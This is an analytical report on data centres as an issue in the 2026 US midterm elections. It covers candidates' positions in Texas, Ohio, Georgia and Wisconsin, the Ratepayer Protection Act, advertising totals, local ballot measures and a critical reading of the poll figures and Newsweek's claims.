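| Pause | A temporary halt | Gina Hinojosa (Democrat, Texas governor); Keisha Lance Bottoms (Democrat, Georgia governor); Governor Kelly Ayotte (Republican, New Hampshire); David Crowley (Democrat, Wisconsin governor), from October |
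| Ban | No new data centres | Cait Conley (Democrat, New York House seat) |

The order is approximate, because a permanent charge could deter more projects than a six-month pause, and many candidates held several of these positions at once. Local consent is the hardest to place, because it sounds strict but often describes existing law. Scalise, the House majority leader, praised the benefits of data centres and said "let locals make the choice" in the same speech (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*).

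Few prominent candidates promised a ban, and some Democrats would not support a pause. Crowley opposed any moratorium on construction until two weeks before the election. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had criticised the national halt that Bernie Sanders proposed. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, imposed new rules on how the state authorises data centres but let construction continue.

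Some Republicans also supported a pause. Besides Ayotte, Perry Johnson, who lost the Republican primary for governor of Michigan, had advertised his support for a statewide moratorium.

### Texas

Texas has more planned data centres than any other state, and Democrats there attacked them in campaigns for offices with very different powers. Ruddock describes how Hinojosa, who was running against Governor Greg Abbott, had called on him by late July to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. The Texas legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so without a special session the moratorium would have lasted until at least January 2027.

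In June, Abbott asked regulators only to make data centres pay for their infrastructure, but on 3 August he ordered his audit. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) interprets the audit as an attempt to limit the political damage. Abbott also had a practical reason, because the state's queue for grid connections was enormous. By the end of October, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) listed him among the Republicans who wanted restrictions.

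Hinojosa's and Abbott's positions were now fairly close in practice. Both would have used the governor's authority to pause projects. Her pause was to end when legislators passed restrictions, and his when state officials finished checking the projects, whether or not any law changed.

Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, projects that the exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion. A US senator has no vote on state taxes, so Talarico could only offer his support for ending it. He also said that the federal government should step in, which he could work on as a senator.

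Clayton Tucker, the Democratic candidate for agriculture commissioner, talked mostly about water. He told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere feared for their dwindling supplies, and quoted a local saying that "whiskey's for drinking and water's for fighting" (ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026)). An agriculture commissioner cannot refuse a data centre, but the argument reached rural voters who had rarely supported Democrats.

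### Ohio and South Carolina

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat trying to return to the Senate, probably did more than any other candidate to make data centres a campaign issue. He had three broadcast advertisements on the subject by late August, and he also spent the most on digital advertisements about it, at $437,238. He targeted Husted, who had championed data centres as Ohio's lieutenant governor before joining the Senate.

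Brown's advertisements called Husted the "Face of Data Centers". In one, Brown said a very large project in Wood County had come to northwest Ohio because Husted "gave away $2.5 billion" to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, according to Newsweek. Brown's supporters also accused Husted of causing electricity bills to "spike by thousands of dollars", as MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported.

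Both claims are exaggerated. A lieutenant governor can promote a tax exemption but cannot enact one, and nobody has shown that data centres added thousands of dollars to a household's bills. In the PJM region, which includes Ohio, their effect on capacity prices adds about $10 a month to a typical bill, which would take more than 16 years to add up to $2,000. The full effect is probably larger, but hardly large enough to support the claim.

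Husted denied that he had changed his mind. "It's not really a shift," he told Spectrum News, saying he had always wanted the companies to pay local property taxes and hire local people. But those conditions for welcoming a data centre do not protect other customers from higher electricity rates, and his bill on electricity costs was new. He was not advertising on the subject in early September. Otterbein and Thompson found that by 31 October Democrats had spent nearly $28 million on data-centre advertisements in Ohio and Republicans had spent nothing.

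Kaptur, whose House district is also in Ohio, attacked her opponent, Derek Merrin, over $2 billion in support for data centres. "I'll never give tax breaks for data centers," she said in an advertisement quoted in the *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. Like Talarico, she was campaigning against tax breaks that state legislators control.

In South Carolina, Annie Andrews nicknamed Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". Her advertisements presented Graham as a puppet of Trump who cared more about promoting a data centre than about the cost of living. Graham was the AI industry's largest beneficiary in the general election, which made it easier to suggest that she was working for someone other than her constituents. Andrews could use the nickname in a few seconds of an advertisement about prices, without explaining how rates or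 tax exemptions work.

### Georgia's Republican primary

In Georgia, some of the most expensive attacks came before the general election, in a contest between Republicans. According to an NPR analysis published by MPR News, groups had spent $12.8 million by the end of August on nine advertisements mentioning data centres in the race for governor. Six of them opposed Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, who lost the Republican runoff in June to Rick Jackson, a healthcare billionaire. Those six used data centres mainly to support allegations that Jones was corrupt.

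Bottoms, the Democratic nominee, went further and called for a statewide pause in construction. Georgia legislators had already considered a similar pause but had not passed it, and a governor would probably have needed their agreement to make one last.

Jackson's supporters and opponents of Jones had spent months telling Republican voters that data centres were linked to political favours. That must have made it harder for the party to argue in the autumn that data centres were simply good for Georgia.

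### How Republicans pushed Crowley and Shapiro

Both candidates for governor of Wisconsin had supported data centres. Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, had suggested that the state could become a global hub for them. Tom Tiffany, a Republican member of the House, had voted for a bill to speed up permits (Kertscher, 2026, *Have David Crowley and Tom Tiffany both expressed support for data centers?*). On 18 August, neither candidate supported a moratorium (Spears, 2026, *Data Centers a Hot Issue As Governor’s Race Takes Off*).

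Tiffany attacked first, and by the same day he was running advertisements about "Data Center David Crowley", according to Calvi (2026) in *Wisconsin governor race*. One included the claim that Crowley would not "roll back data center tax incentives" and the warning "Our lakes run dry, family farms paved over." Two days later Tiffany began a "Protect Our Farmland Tour", claiming that Crowley's plan would destroy at least 100,000 acres. That is enough land for a hundred 1,000-acre data-centre campuses, so the figure looks more like a worst case than a forecast.

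Crowley's allies replied with the argument Democrats were using elsewhere. In August, a group called Believe in Wisconsin spent $634,795 on an advertisement promising that he would lower costs, make housing affordable and stop data centres from making energy bills "skyrocket". The advertisement did not answer Tiffany's complaint about tax breaks, but Crowley later gave way on them. Focal News' *Crowley backs ending Wisconsin’s data center tax breaks* (2026) reported on 16 October that he would sign a repeal, which he had earlier been reluctant to do.

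On 20 October Crowley also called for a pause in data centre development while Wisconsin studied the industry's environmental effects, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin data center review prompts Crowley to urge temporary halt to projects* (2026). The state had agreed to the study to settle a lawsuit by the Sierra Club, an environmental group, over permits for a project in Port Washington.

ABC News, which carried the Associated Press's report, attributes Crowley's change of position to pressure from Tiffany. The timing is consistent with that, though the settlement also gave Crowley a reason to change his mind without admitting he had been wrong. In any case, Tiffany had helped push Crowley towards a stricter policy than the one Tiffany had supported in August.

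Something similar happened in Pennsylvania. In 2025 Shapiro had declared the state "all in on AI". His Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, accused him of being too favourable to technology companies, and he moved towards restrictions. Pennsylvania had 16 data centres operating but 273 planned, more than any state except Texas and Virginia, so most of its voters were judging projects that had not been built.

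Both cases suggest that Democrats and Republicans did not divide neatly into opponents and defenders of data centres. Brookings cites a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, in which both parties' posts about data centres turned from mostly positive to negative, and Republicans were more negative than Democrats. Republicans who still liked data centres may have posted less about them, which would make the party look more hostile than it was.

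### Bills, water, tax breaks and corruption

Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption". In the argument he described, voters were paying more for electricity and having trouble with water while the companies they blamed received public money through tax breaks. The tax breaks made voters complain of favouritism as well as high prices.

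This combined several largely unrelated complaints, including electricity rates, water use and tax breaks. A data centre can raise electricity rates without using much water, for example. A candidate could mention all the complaints in thirty seconds, and a voter needed to care about only one. In Gallup's survey, equal shares of opponents had named water and energy as their reason.

In rural Texas, local organisers linked the tax breaks to school closures. Matthew Rodriguez, who co-founded a community group in El Paso, told Ruddock that the people who claimed there was no money for schools were giving billions to data centres. He said it felt like "kicking rural Texas while they were down". The exemption only cost the state money for schools if the companies would have built in Texas anyway, because a data centre that is never built there pays no sales tax.

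Republicans could use much of the same message. Michael Franz of the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, told NPR that data centres let Democrats talk about the environment and let Republicans oppose big corporations and "a system that doesn't care about you". In a Florida advertisement, Donalds promised to protect families from data centres that "jack up utility rates". A committee supporting him spent more than $2.5 million on the advertisement. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC network, also backed him, so promising to make data centres pay for their own power was evidently compatible with industry support.

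The best-known advertisements were about money, land and water. They used "AI" mainly to describe the kind of data centre, and they did not mention the September warnings from Amodei and others. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, was unusual in campaigning on both data centres and the warnings, but he too linked data centres mainly to the cost of living. At one of his last campaign stops, in Ypsilanti Township, he supported a local moratorium on a project involving the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

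### Trump's defence of data centres

Trump continued to defend data centres as a source of jobs and a way to stay ahead of China. In August he posted that communities would have reason to refuse them only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". He admitted that the industry could "use a little public relations help".

The economic argument has some merit, as the tax revenue at stake in Loudoun County, Virginia, and Jay, Maine, shows. But Trump's claim that there was no other reason to refuse is wrong, since a prosperous suburb may object to noise, or a farming county may be short of water. The claim also insulted many of his own supporters. In a late-August survey of 1,000 people by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 52 per cent of Republicans said they would oppose a local AI data centre, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House*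 (2026).

Republican strategists were more worried than the president. The committee that runs the party's Senate campaigns called data centres a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" in an internal memo. It warned the technology industry that if Husted lost, politicians across the country would become wary of data centres. A Republican operative told NPR anonymously that the most popular answer was to allow data centres "as long as they pay for their own energy". The party's leaders in Congress turned that idea into a bill.

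### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, on 18 June. Both were in danger of losing their seats. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026), Castor said that a company building a data centre should pay for the power and upgrades it needs, "not families, not farmers, not small businesses".

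The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, known as PURPA, which lists standards that state regulators must consider. The version offered in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), would add a standard for data centres with a peak demand of 100 MW or more at one site. It has two main parts:

- The data centre's rate must recover "the full, incremental cost" of any new power plant, transmission line or local equipment needed to serve it, even if it closes or ends its contract early.
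- The utility must obtain a financial guarantee or a contribution from the data centre before it builds any of this.

These terms would address cost shifting and abandoned equipment, two of the risks that worry consumer advocates most. But no state would have to adopt them. Regulators would have a year to begin considering the standard or set a hearing date, and two years to decide whether to adopt it.

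The exemptions were also wide. The standard would apply only to data centres that signed or requested a contract after the bill became law. A state would not have to consider it for a utility if regulators had already held a proceeding on a comparable standard, whatever the outcome, or if the legislature had voted on one. Many states had already done so. The threshold was high compared with AEP Ohio's existing terms, which start at 25 MW.

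The bill would also have done little about the higher wholesale prices that data centres' demand can cause. Castor's claim that families would not pay was therefore too strong, even for a state that adopted the standard in full.

The wording was weak for a legal reason. States set retail electricity rates, and the Supreme Court upheld PURPA in 1982 partly because the law only required states to consider the federal standards. A bill ordering state regulators to adopt a particular rate would have been easier to challenge.

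The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill on 21 July by 52 votes to 0. *House committee approves data center energy bill* (Davidson, 2026) described the bill as the first major bipartisan effort in Congress to deal with data centres' effects on energy. Steelmakers dropped their objections because an amendment had limited the bill to computing facilities. *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the data-centre industry opposed late changes to the text.

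Republicans in close races pressed their leaders for a vote, and the House passed the bill on 16 September by 417 to 3. The three votes against came from progressive Democrats Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Delia Ramirez of Illinois. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, voted for it but called it "imperfect". Speaker Mike Johnson's office announced that the bill "ensures" that companies are responsible for the costs (*House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act*, 2026), but the bill imposes only a duty to consider a standard.

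The next day, Husted asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, which any one senator can prevent. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected because the standard was voluntary. He instead asked the Senate to pass his own bill, which would have required large customers to finance the grid infrastructure they need. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected to that, as Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) describes.

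Husted defended his bill partly as a way to keep data centres being built. He said that if people believed each one would raise their electricity bills, communities would reject them, construction would slow and "China will gain ground". Heinrich wanted developers to do more than pay, and called for steps including making them save water and consult communities. Husted's bill would not have required either.

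On 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 43 in favour of taking up the House bill, three short of the 60 needed. Four Democrats voted in favour: Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. The senators then left to campaign, and the bill had not become law by the election.

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said that Democrats had blocked the bill to deny Republicans a win in an election year. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called it "toothless", according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Both are probably right. Nearly every House Democrat had voted for the same text two weeks earlier, so its weakness alone does not explain why Senate Democrats opposed it. Passing it would have given Husted an answer to Brown's advertisements.

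Blocking the bill made little difference to ratepayers. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, told Roll Call that the bill was useful for showing bipartisan support but would have a limited direct effect.

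### What the advertising totals measure

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to AdImpact figures that the Associated Press published after the election. Newsweek's figure was much smaller, at $140 million, mostly because it covered only advertising against data centres by Democratic campaigns and their allies.

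Newsweek did not name its source, but its figure of $140 million matches one that AdImpact had given Otterbein and Thompson a few days earlier. They reported that Democrats had spent $140 million on general-election advertisements about data centres up to 31 October, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million, for a total of $173 million. Newsweek's figure therefore probably covers only Democrats' spending in the general election.

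| AdImpact total | Period | What it counts | Division between the parties | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.6 million | January to late August | Broadcast advertisements about data centres | Democrats 73%, Republicans 26% | AdImpact |
| More than $45 million | January to August | Advertisements mentioning data centres, in races for governor, House and Senate | Nearly equal | MPR News |
| $173 million | General election, to 31 October | Advertisements about data centres | Democrats $140 million, Republicans $28 million | Otterbein and Thompson |
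| More than $380 million | Not stated | Television advertisements mentioning data centres, in campaigns large and small | Democrats ahead by more than three to one | ABC News |

If Democrats outspent Republicans by three to one, they spent about $280 million of the $380 million, twice Newsweek's figure. The primaries explain only part of the gap between $380 million and $173 million. Spending in the main races up to the end of August was about $45 million, some of which the $173 million already includes. At least $160 million must have come from elsewhere, such as the last days of the campaign, smaller races and advertisements that mentioned data centres only in passing.

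Passing mentions probably account for a lot of it. AdImpact gives each advertisement up to three issue labels, so one that lists data centres among six complaints may not count as "about" them. The two totals for the period up to August come from the same firm but differ by a factor of six, partly because one covers only broadcast television and partly, it seems, because of the difference between mentioning data centres and being about them. A total based on mentions also includes the full cost of each advertisement, so the one that promised Crowley would deal with costs, housing and data centres would count in full, though only a third of it concerned data centres.

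The $380 million is therefore best read as the cost of all advertisements that mentioned data centres. Campaigns spent less than that on arguing about them, and $173 million is a closer estimate, though it leaves out the final days.

The parties' equal spending up to August is also misleading, because more than half of the Republican money had gone to Georgia, where most of the advertisements in the governor's race attacked another Republican. Democrats had run almost twice as many different advertisements (127 to 67) in more states. Both parties spent far more in the autumn, but Democratic spending grew much faster.

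AdImpact could not find an advertisement that made an openly positive case for data centres when Otterbein and Thompson asked for one. In August the firm had described a positive advertisement by the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas that linked the growth of data centres to Abbott. The two statements may cover different periods, but even counting the Texas advertisement, the industry's supporters had aired almost none.

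The money went mainly to states with close races. Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania accounted for about $95 million of the $173 million. Texas, with the most planned data centres, came fifth with just over $11 million, so Virginia, which has the second most, must have received less. A single state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs drew more than $4 million, about equally from the two parties, in an area where residents had fought a planned cluster of data centres.

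## The November results and what they show about voters

Democrats, who had paid for most of the data-centre advertising, won across the country on 3 November. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, put their total at 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats by 6 November and called it the biggest congressional landslide in half a century. According to ABC News, they took at least five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. They also gained full control of state government (the governorship and both legislative chambers) in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan.

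Several winners had campaigned hard against data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and David Crowley in Wisconsin, who had both called for a pause in construction, won their races for governor.

A party that wins nearly everywhere will also win where its candidates attacked data centres, so these victories alone are weak evidence of what voters thought about data centres. Local ballot measures are better evidence because people could vote on data centres separately from choosing a party.

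### Forty of 41 local measures

The side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of the 41 local measures Ballotpedia counted on 3 November, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures against data centres. Five were complete bans, twelve were partial bans, mostly on large sites, and three were six-month construction moratoriums in Maine. The other seven included zoning rules, advisory votes and requirements for a public vote on big projects. Voters also rejected 13 measures in favour of data centres, seven of them advisory. The side that wanted limits had also won six local votes earlier in the year.

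Ohio held 21 of the 41 data centre measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) calls the state the epicentre of the movement against data centres.

One of the Ohio contests was in Wilmington, where the city council had rezoned about 546 acres of rural land in February for a proposed $6 billion data centre. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings, by about 80 per cent (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). In Morgan County, Illinois, 88 per cent of more than 10,000 ballots favoured restricting data centres. In Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, 83 per cent voted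 to lock in an existing ban, with some ballots still to be counted.

These places have very different politics. In the 2024 presidential election, Donald Trump won about three-quarters of the vote in Clinton County, which contains Wilmington, and about two-thirds in Morgan County. Kamala Harris won about 65 per cent in Los Angeles County, which contains Alhambra. If Morgan County's 2026 voters were similar to its 2024 voters, at least four in five Trump supporters there must have voted for restrictions, because only 12 per cent of all voters opposed them.

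Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, made the same point in a Newsweek discussion a week after the election. He said of the places that passed restrictions that "you don't see much of a difference between Democrats and Republicans" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted rejected a rule requiring an outside review and a public hearing before the town could approve a large industrial project. The wording did not mention data centres, which may explain the result. Lundry, who tracked the local measures, found that opponents of data centres did much better when the question named them or concerned a particular project.

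| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restricting data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Construction moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
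| Financial conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

These averages come from different towns, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But the low average for procedural rules suggests that people voted against data centres more readily than for new review requirements. In Grove City, Ohio, a rule requiring a public vote on big developments passed with only 55 per cent.

The table adds up to 47 measures, six more than Ballotpedia counted. Part of the difference comes from Maine, where Lundry found seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia found three. Under the rules in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker counts voter-approval requirements written to stop a data centre, even if they do not name one. On Lundry's count, the side against data centres won 46 of the 47 measures, so the choice of list barely changes the overall result.

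Both counts make the result look more national than it was. Four of the 40 victories came from Wilmington, all from a dispute over one project. Opponents had also put those four measures on the ballot, so "pro-development proposal" is a slightly misleading label. Towns generally hold such votes only if residents gather signatures or officials ask for one. That is most likely where a project has already angered people, since towns that welcomed a data centre had little reason to vote on it.

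Only about 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, and 73 per cent of them wanted restrictions. That turnout is roughly a quarter of one per cent of the more than 110 million people who vote in a typical midterm.

Exit polls, which survey people who have just voted, help to fill that gap. NBC News and CBS News both found that 76 per cent of voters opposed a data centre in their community, but the two networks have shared exit polling in past elections, so both figures may come from the same interviews. A separate Associated Press survey also found about three-quarters opposed. The local measures therefore seem to have given a roughly accurate picture of what voters wanted near their homes.

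In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 per cent on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent in their own town. Few of the voters who passed local bans were probably ever asked about a national ban, but these figures suggest it would have been much less popular.

### What the winning candidates had promised

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs according to ABC News, counted how many of the winners had promised restrictions. Its researchers checked 950 Democratic and Republican candidates for Congress and 74 candidates for governor for publicly documented positions on data centres. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026), published on 5 November, gives the results for the races decided by then.

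| Documented position | Elected to Congress | Elected governor |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation or conditional development | 246 | 20 |
| Ban or moratorium | 61 | 12 |
| Only a vote for the Ratepayer Protection Act | 68 | Not applicable |
| Support for development, with no restriction | 3 | 0 |
| Unclassified, or no documented position | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 393 | 34 |

On these figures, 78 per cent of the new members of Congress and 94 per cent of the governors supported regulation or something stricter. But the regulation category is very wide. It could include both a candidate who wanted many more data centres, provided their operators paid for the electricity, and one who wanted strict limits on water use and noise.

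The second category includes support for a ban or moratorium at the federal, state or local level. It would include a member of Congress who backed a six-month pause in one county, so the 61 cannot all be assumed to support the national halt that Bernie Sanders proposed. Only four of them won Senate seats.

Data Center Watch was right to list separately the 68 members whose position was known only from their vote for the Ratepayer Protection Act. That bill was weak, and nearly every member of the House had voted for it. Including the 68 would have raised the share in favour of regulation to 95 per cent without showing what they would support next.

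The parties differed most over stopping data centre construction. Among those elected to Congress, 23 per cent of Democrats supported a ban or moratorium, compared with 3 per cent of Republicans. Among governors, the shares were 50 and 8 per cent, and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire was the only Republican in favour.

The count does not show that the winners' positions helped them win, because the losers' positions would have to be different, and when nearly every candidate favours some kind of regulation, nearly every winner will too. Before the election, Data Center Watch had found widespread support for more regulation among candidates generally. By the autumn, Abbott had ordered an audit and Husted had sponsored a bill on electricity costs.

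### Why polls found both 56 per cent and 1 per cent

In the NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial factor (23 per cent) or a major factor (33 per cent) in their vote for Congress. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found after the election that only 1 per cent of voters named AI as what drove their vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said at the Newsweek discussion that AI was "literally the bottom option".

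The two results are compatible because the questions were different. NBC asked voters to rate each issue separately, so they could call any number of issues major. In the same poll, 90 per cent rated government corruption crucial or major, 89 per cent the cost of living, 74 per cent the war in Iran and 73 per cent immigration enforcement. With the share for AI and data centres, the total is 382 per cent, so the average voter gave one of those two ratings to nearly four of the five issues.

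Cygnal's figure comes from a question that allowed only one answer, so it shows only what mattered most to each person. It probably also understates the effect of data centres. Someone who voted over an electricity bill and blamed a data centre for it would most likely have chosen the cost of living instead of AI.

| Poll | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Rate AI and data centres as a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major |
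| AP Voter Poll | Rate AI data centres as a factor in their vote | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot.ai, first half of sample | Say how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced them | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot.ai, second half of sample | Say first whether the positions influenced them at all | 33% influenced |
| TrueDot.ai, whole sample | Name the most important issue in their vote | 3% data centres |
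| Cygnal | Name what drove their vote | 1% AI |

TrueDot.ai's survey is especially useful because it tested the effect of wording. OpenAI paid for the survey, which covered 1,952 registered voters on 29 October. The firm randomly split them into two halves. One half had to say how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, which assumes some influence. The other half could first say that there was none. The share reporting an influence was 57 per cent in the first half and 33 per cent in the second. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance would normally explain a gap of only about 4 points, so almost all of the 24-point gap came from the wording.

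The same firm questioned both halves in the same week, so OpenAI's interest in a low number does not explain the difference between them. If anything, the experiment suggests that NBC's format produces high figures for most issues. The 33 per cent is a better guide to how many people thought candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them. Even this is an upper limit on changed votes, because a loyal Democrat can be influenced by an issue and still vote Democratic.

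Some articles dropped these distinctions when they repeated the NBC figure. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority had called data centres "a top issue", though at least four other issues rated higher. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, cites Time magazine as saying that 56 per cent called them a "major" factor, but that figure combines the two ratings. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) said more carefully that data centres mattered to over half of voters but were not the most crucial issue.

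In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about a quarter called AI data centres crucial, close to NBC's 23 per cent. Roughly half said the same of the cost of living and corruption, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters chose the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and three in ten chose the state of democracy.

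Lundry concludes that this was an election about affordability, and that data centres were "the part of it voters could see". The other surveys mostly support his conclusion. In TrueDot.ai's survey, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centres, at 23 per cent, ahead of harm from AI and strain on the grid at 15 per cent each. In a University of Houston poll, 76 per cent of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. Some voters were also angry about being ignored. In TrueDot.ai's survey, 28 per cent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 per cent who mentioned the data centres themselves.

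#### Did opposition help Democrats?

CBS News says that opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, since most people who opposed the centres voted Democratic. This is weak evidence, because opponents made up three-quarters of all voters. Democrats won the election comfortably, so a group that large would probably have leaned towards them whatever issue defined it.

In the CBS exit poll, 87 per cent of Democrats, 78 per cent of independents and 62 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Most of those Republicans still voted for Republican candidates. Either party loyalty outweighed their opposition to data centres, or their own candidate had also promised restrictions.

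In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst more cautiously suggest that Republicans' links to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their defeat. Their evidence is their own August survey, in which 65 per cent of adults opposed a local data centre. The survey shows that candidates could have won votes on the issue, but it was taken ten weeks before the election, so it cannot show which party won them.

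Other research suggests that Democrats already had most of the votes. *The Centre Cannot Hold* (ThinkLabour, Weir and Cridland, 2026) reports a finding by Milltown Partners, a consultancy, that Democratic voters reward a candidate's opposition to data centres four times as much as Republican voters do. Opposing data centres could still help in a general election by persuading independents or getting more Democrats to vote, but it would win over relatively few Republicans.

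The best polling evidence for an effect comes from Climate Power, a clean-energy campaign group with an interest in finding one. It published a Hart Research survey of voters in battleground districts, who trusted Democrats over Republicans on AI data centres by 21 points. Neither party had led on the issue in August, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The voters also agreed, by 56 to 20 per cent, that Trump and Republicans put data centres ahead of the American people.

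A shift of 21 points in three months is large and fits the timing of the Democrats' advertising. But voters who turn against a party tend to trust it less on every issue. The shift would be convincing evidence if Democrats had gained much less on other issues over the same months, though the published summary does not include that comparison.

### The defeated "boosters"

Newsweek published the most striking evidence that Republicans had lost seats because of data centres. The day after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had "AI booster" scores on its scorecard of members' votes and statements. It concluded that the strongest supporters of AI were the most likely to lose. A week later, Edwards (2026) repeated the finding in the Newsweek article *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* as a sign that the results reflected concern about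 data centres.

The 87 per cent is the share of losers who were boosters, but the conclusion requires comparing the share of boosters who lost with the share of other Republicans who lost. If nearly all Republicans in close seats were boosters, nearly all the losers would be boosters too, even if data centres had not affected anyone's vote.

The missing number matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40 House Republicans were defending competitive seats and 15 lost, including 13 boosters.

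| Boosters among the 40 | Share of boosters who lost | Share of others who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (60%) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| 30 (75%) | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 35 (88%) | 13 of 35 (37%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Newsweek's article does not give the number of boosters. If there were 24, they would have been four times as likely to lose as the rest, but if there were 35, they would have done slightly better than the rest.

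The closest substitute is the NOTUS survey, in which nearly 70 per cent of Republicans in Congress were generally positive about AI. If the share of boosters in competitive seats were the same, 10 or 11 of the 15 losers would be boosters on average. A random draw of 15 from a large group with that share would include 13 or more boosters about one time in eight. Scientists usually take such a difference seriously only if chance would produce it one time in twenty or less. If the true share were 80 per cent, a draw would include 13 or more boosters about two times in five.

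The true share may well be that high. Newsweek describes the average Republican score on data centres as "Lean Booster", so the typical House Republican was a booster if leaning counts. The label also covers people with quite different records. One of the 13 was Gabe Evans of Colorado, who had introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act.

Evans's defeat also has more than one possible explanation. In *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, Curi (2026) had named the race as one to watch because Evans's opponent, Manny Rutinel, had sponsored what she calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. Voters might have preferred Rutinel's record on AI, or they might equally have turned against Evans because he was a Republican in a close seat in a terrible year for his party.

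The list of 15 was probably incomplete as well, because Newsweek published its article while many races were still undecided. Democrats had won 215 House seats in 2024, so 259 would be a gain of 44, though some of the gains came without defeating an incumbent, for example where a member had retired. If even a few incumbents whose defeats were called later had no booster scores, the 87 per cent would fall noticeably.

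#### Errors in the Senate figures

Newsweek also reported that "two of the five incumbent Republican senators who were defeated, or 60 percent," had booster scores. Two of five is 40 per cent. The 60 per cent appears to include a third senator, Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom the same sentence mentions for the campaign money she received from the AI industry. The scores are based on votes and statements, not campaign money.

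Newsweek names two boosters, Husted and Ashley Hinson of Iowa. Hinson was not an incumbent senator. An Associated Press caption from a rally on 1 November, in Scripps News' *Cost of living, corruption top issues and voters deeply unhappy with Trump* (2026), identifies her as a House member running for the Senate. So Husted is the only defeated senator whom the article names as having a booster score. That is one of five, or one of four if Newsweek counted Hinson among the five, and either is far too few to support a conclusion about voters.

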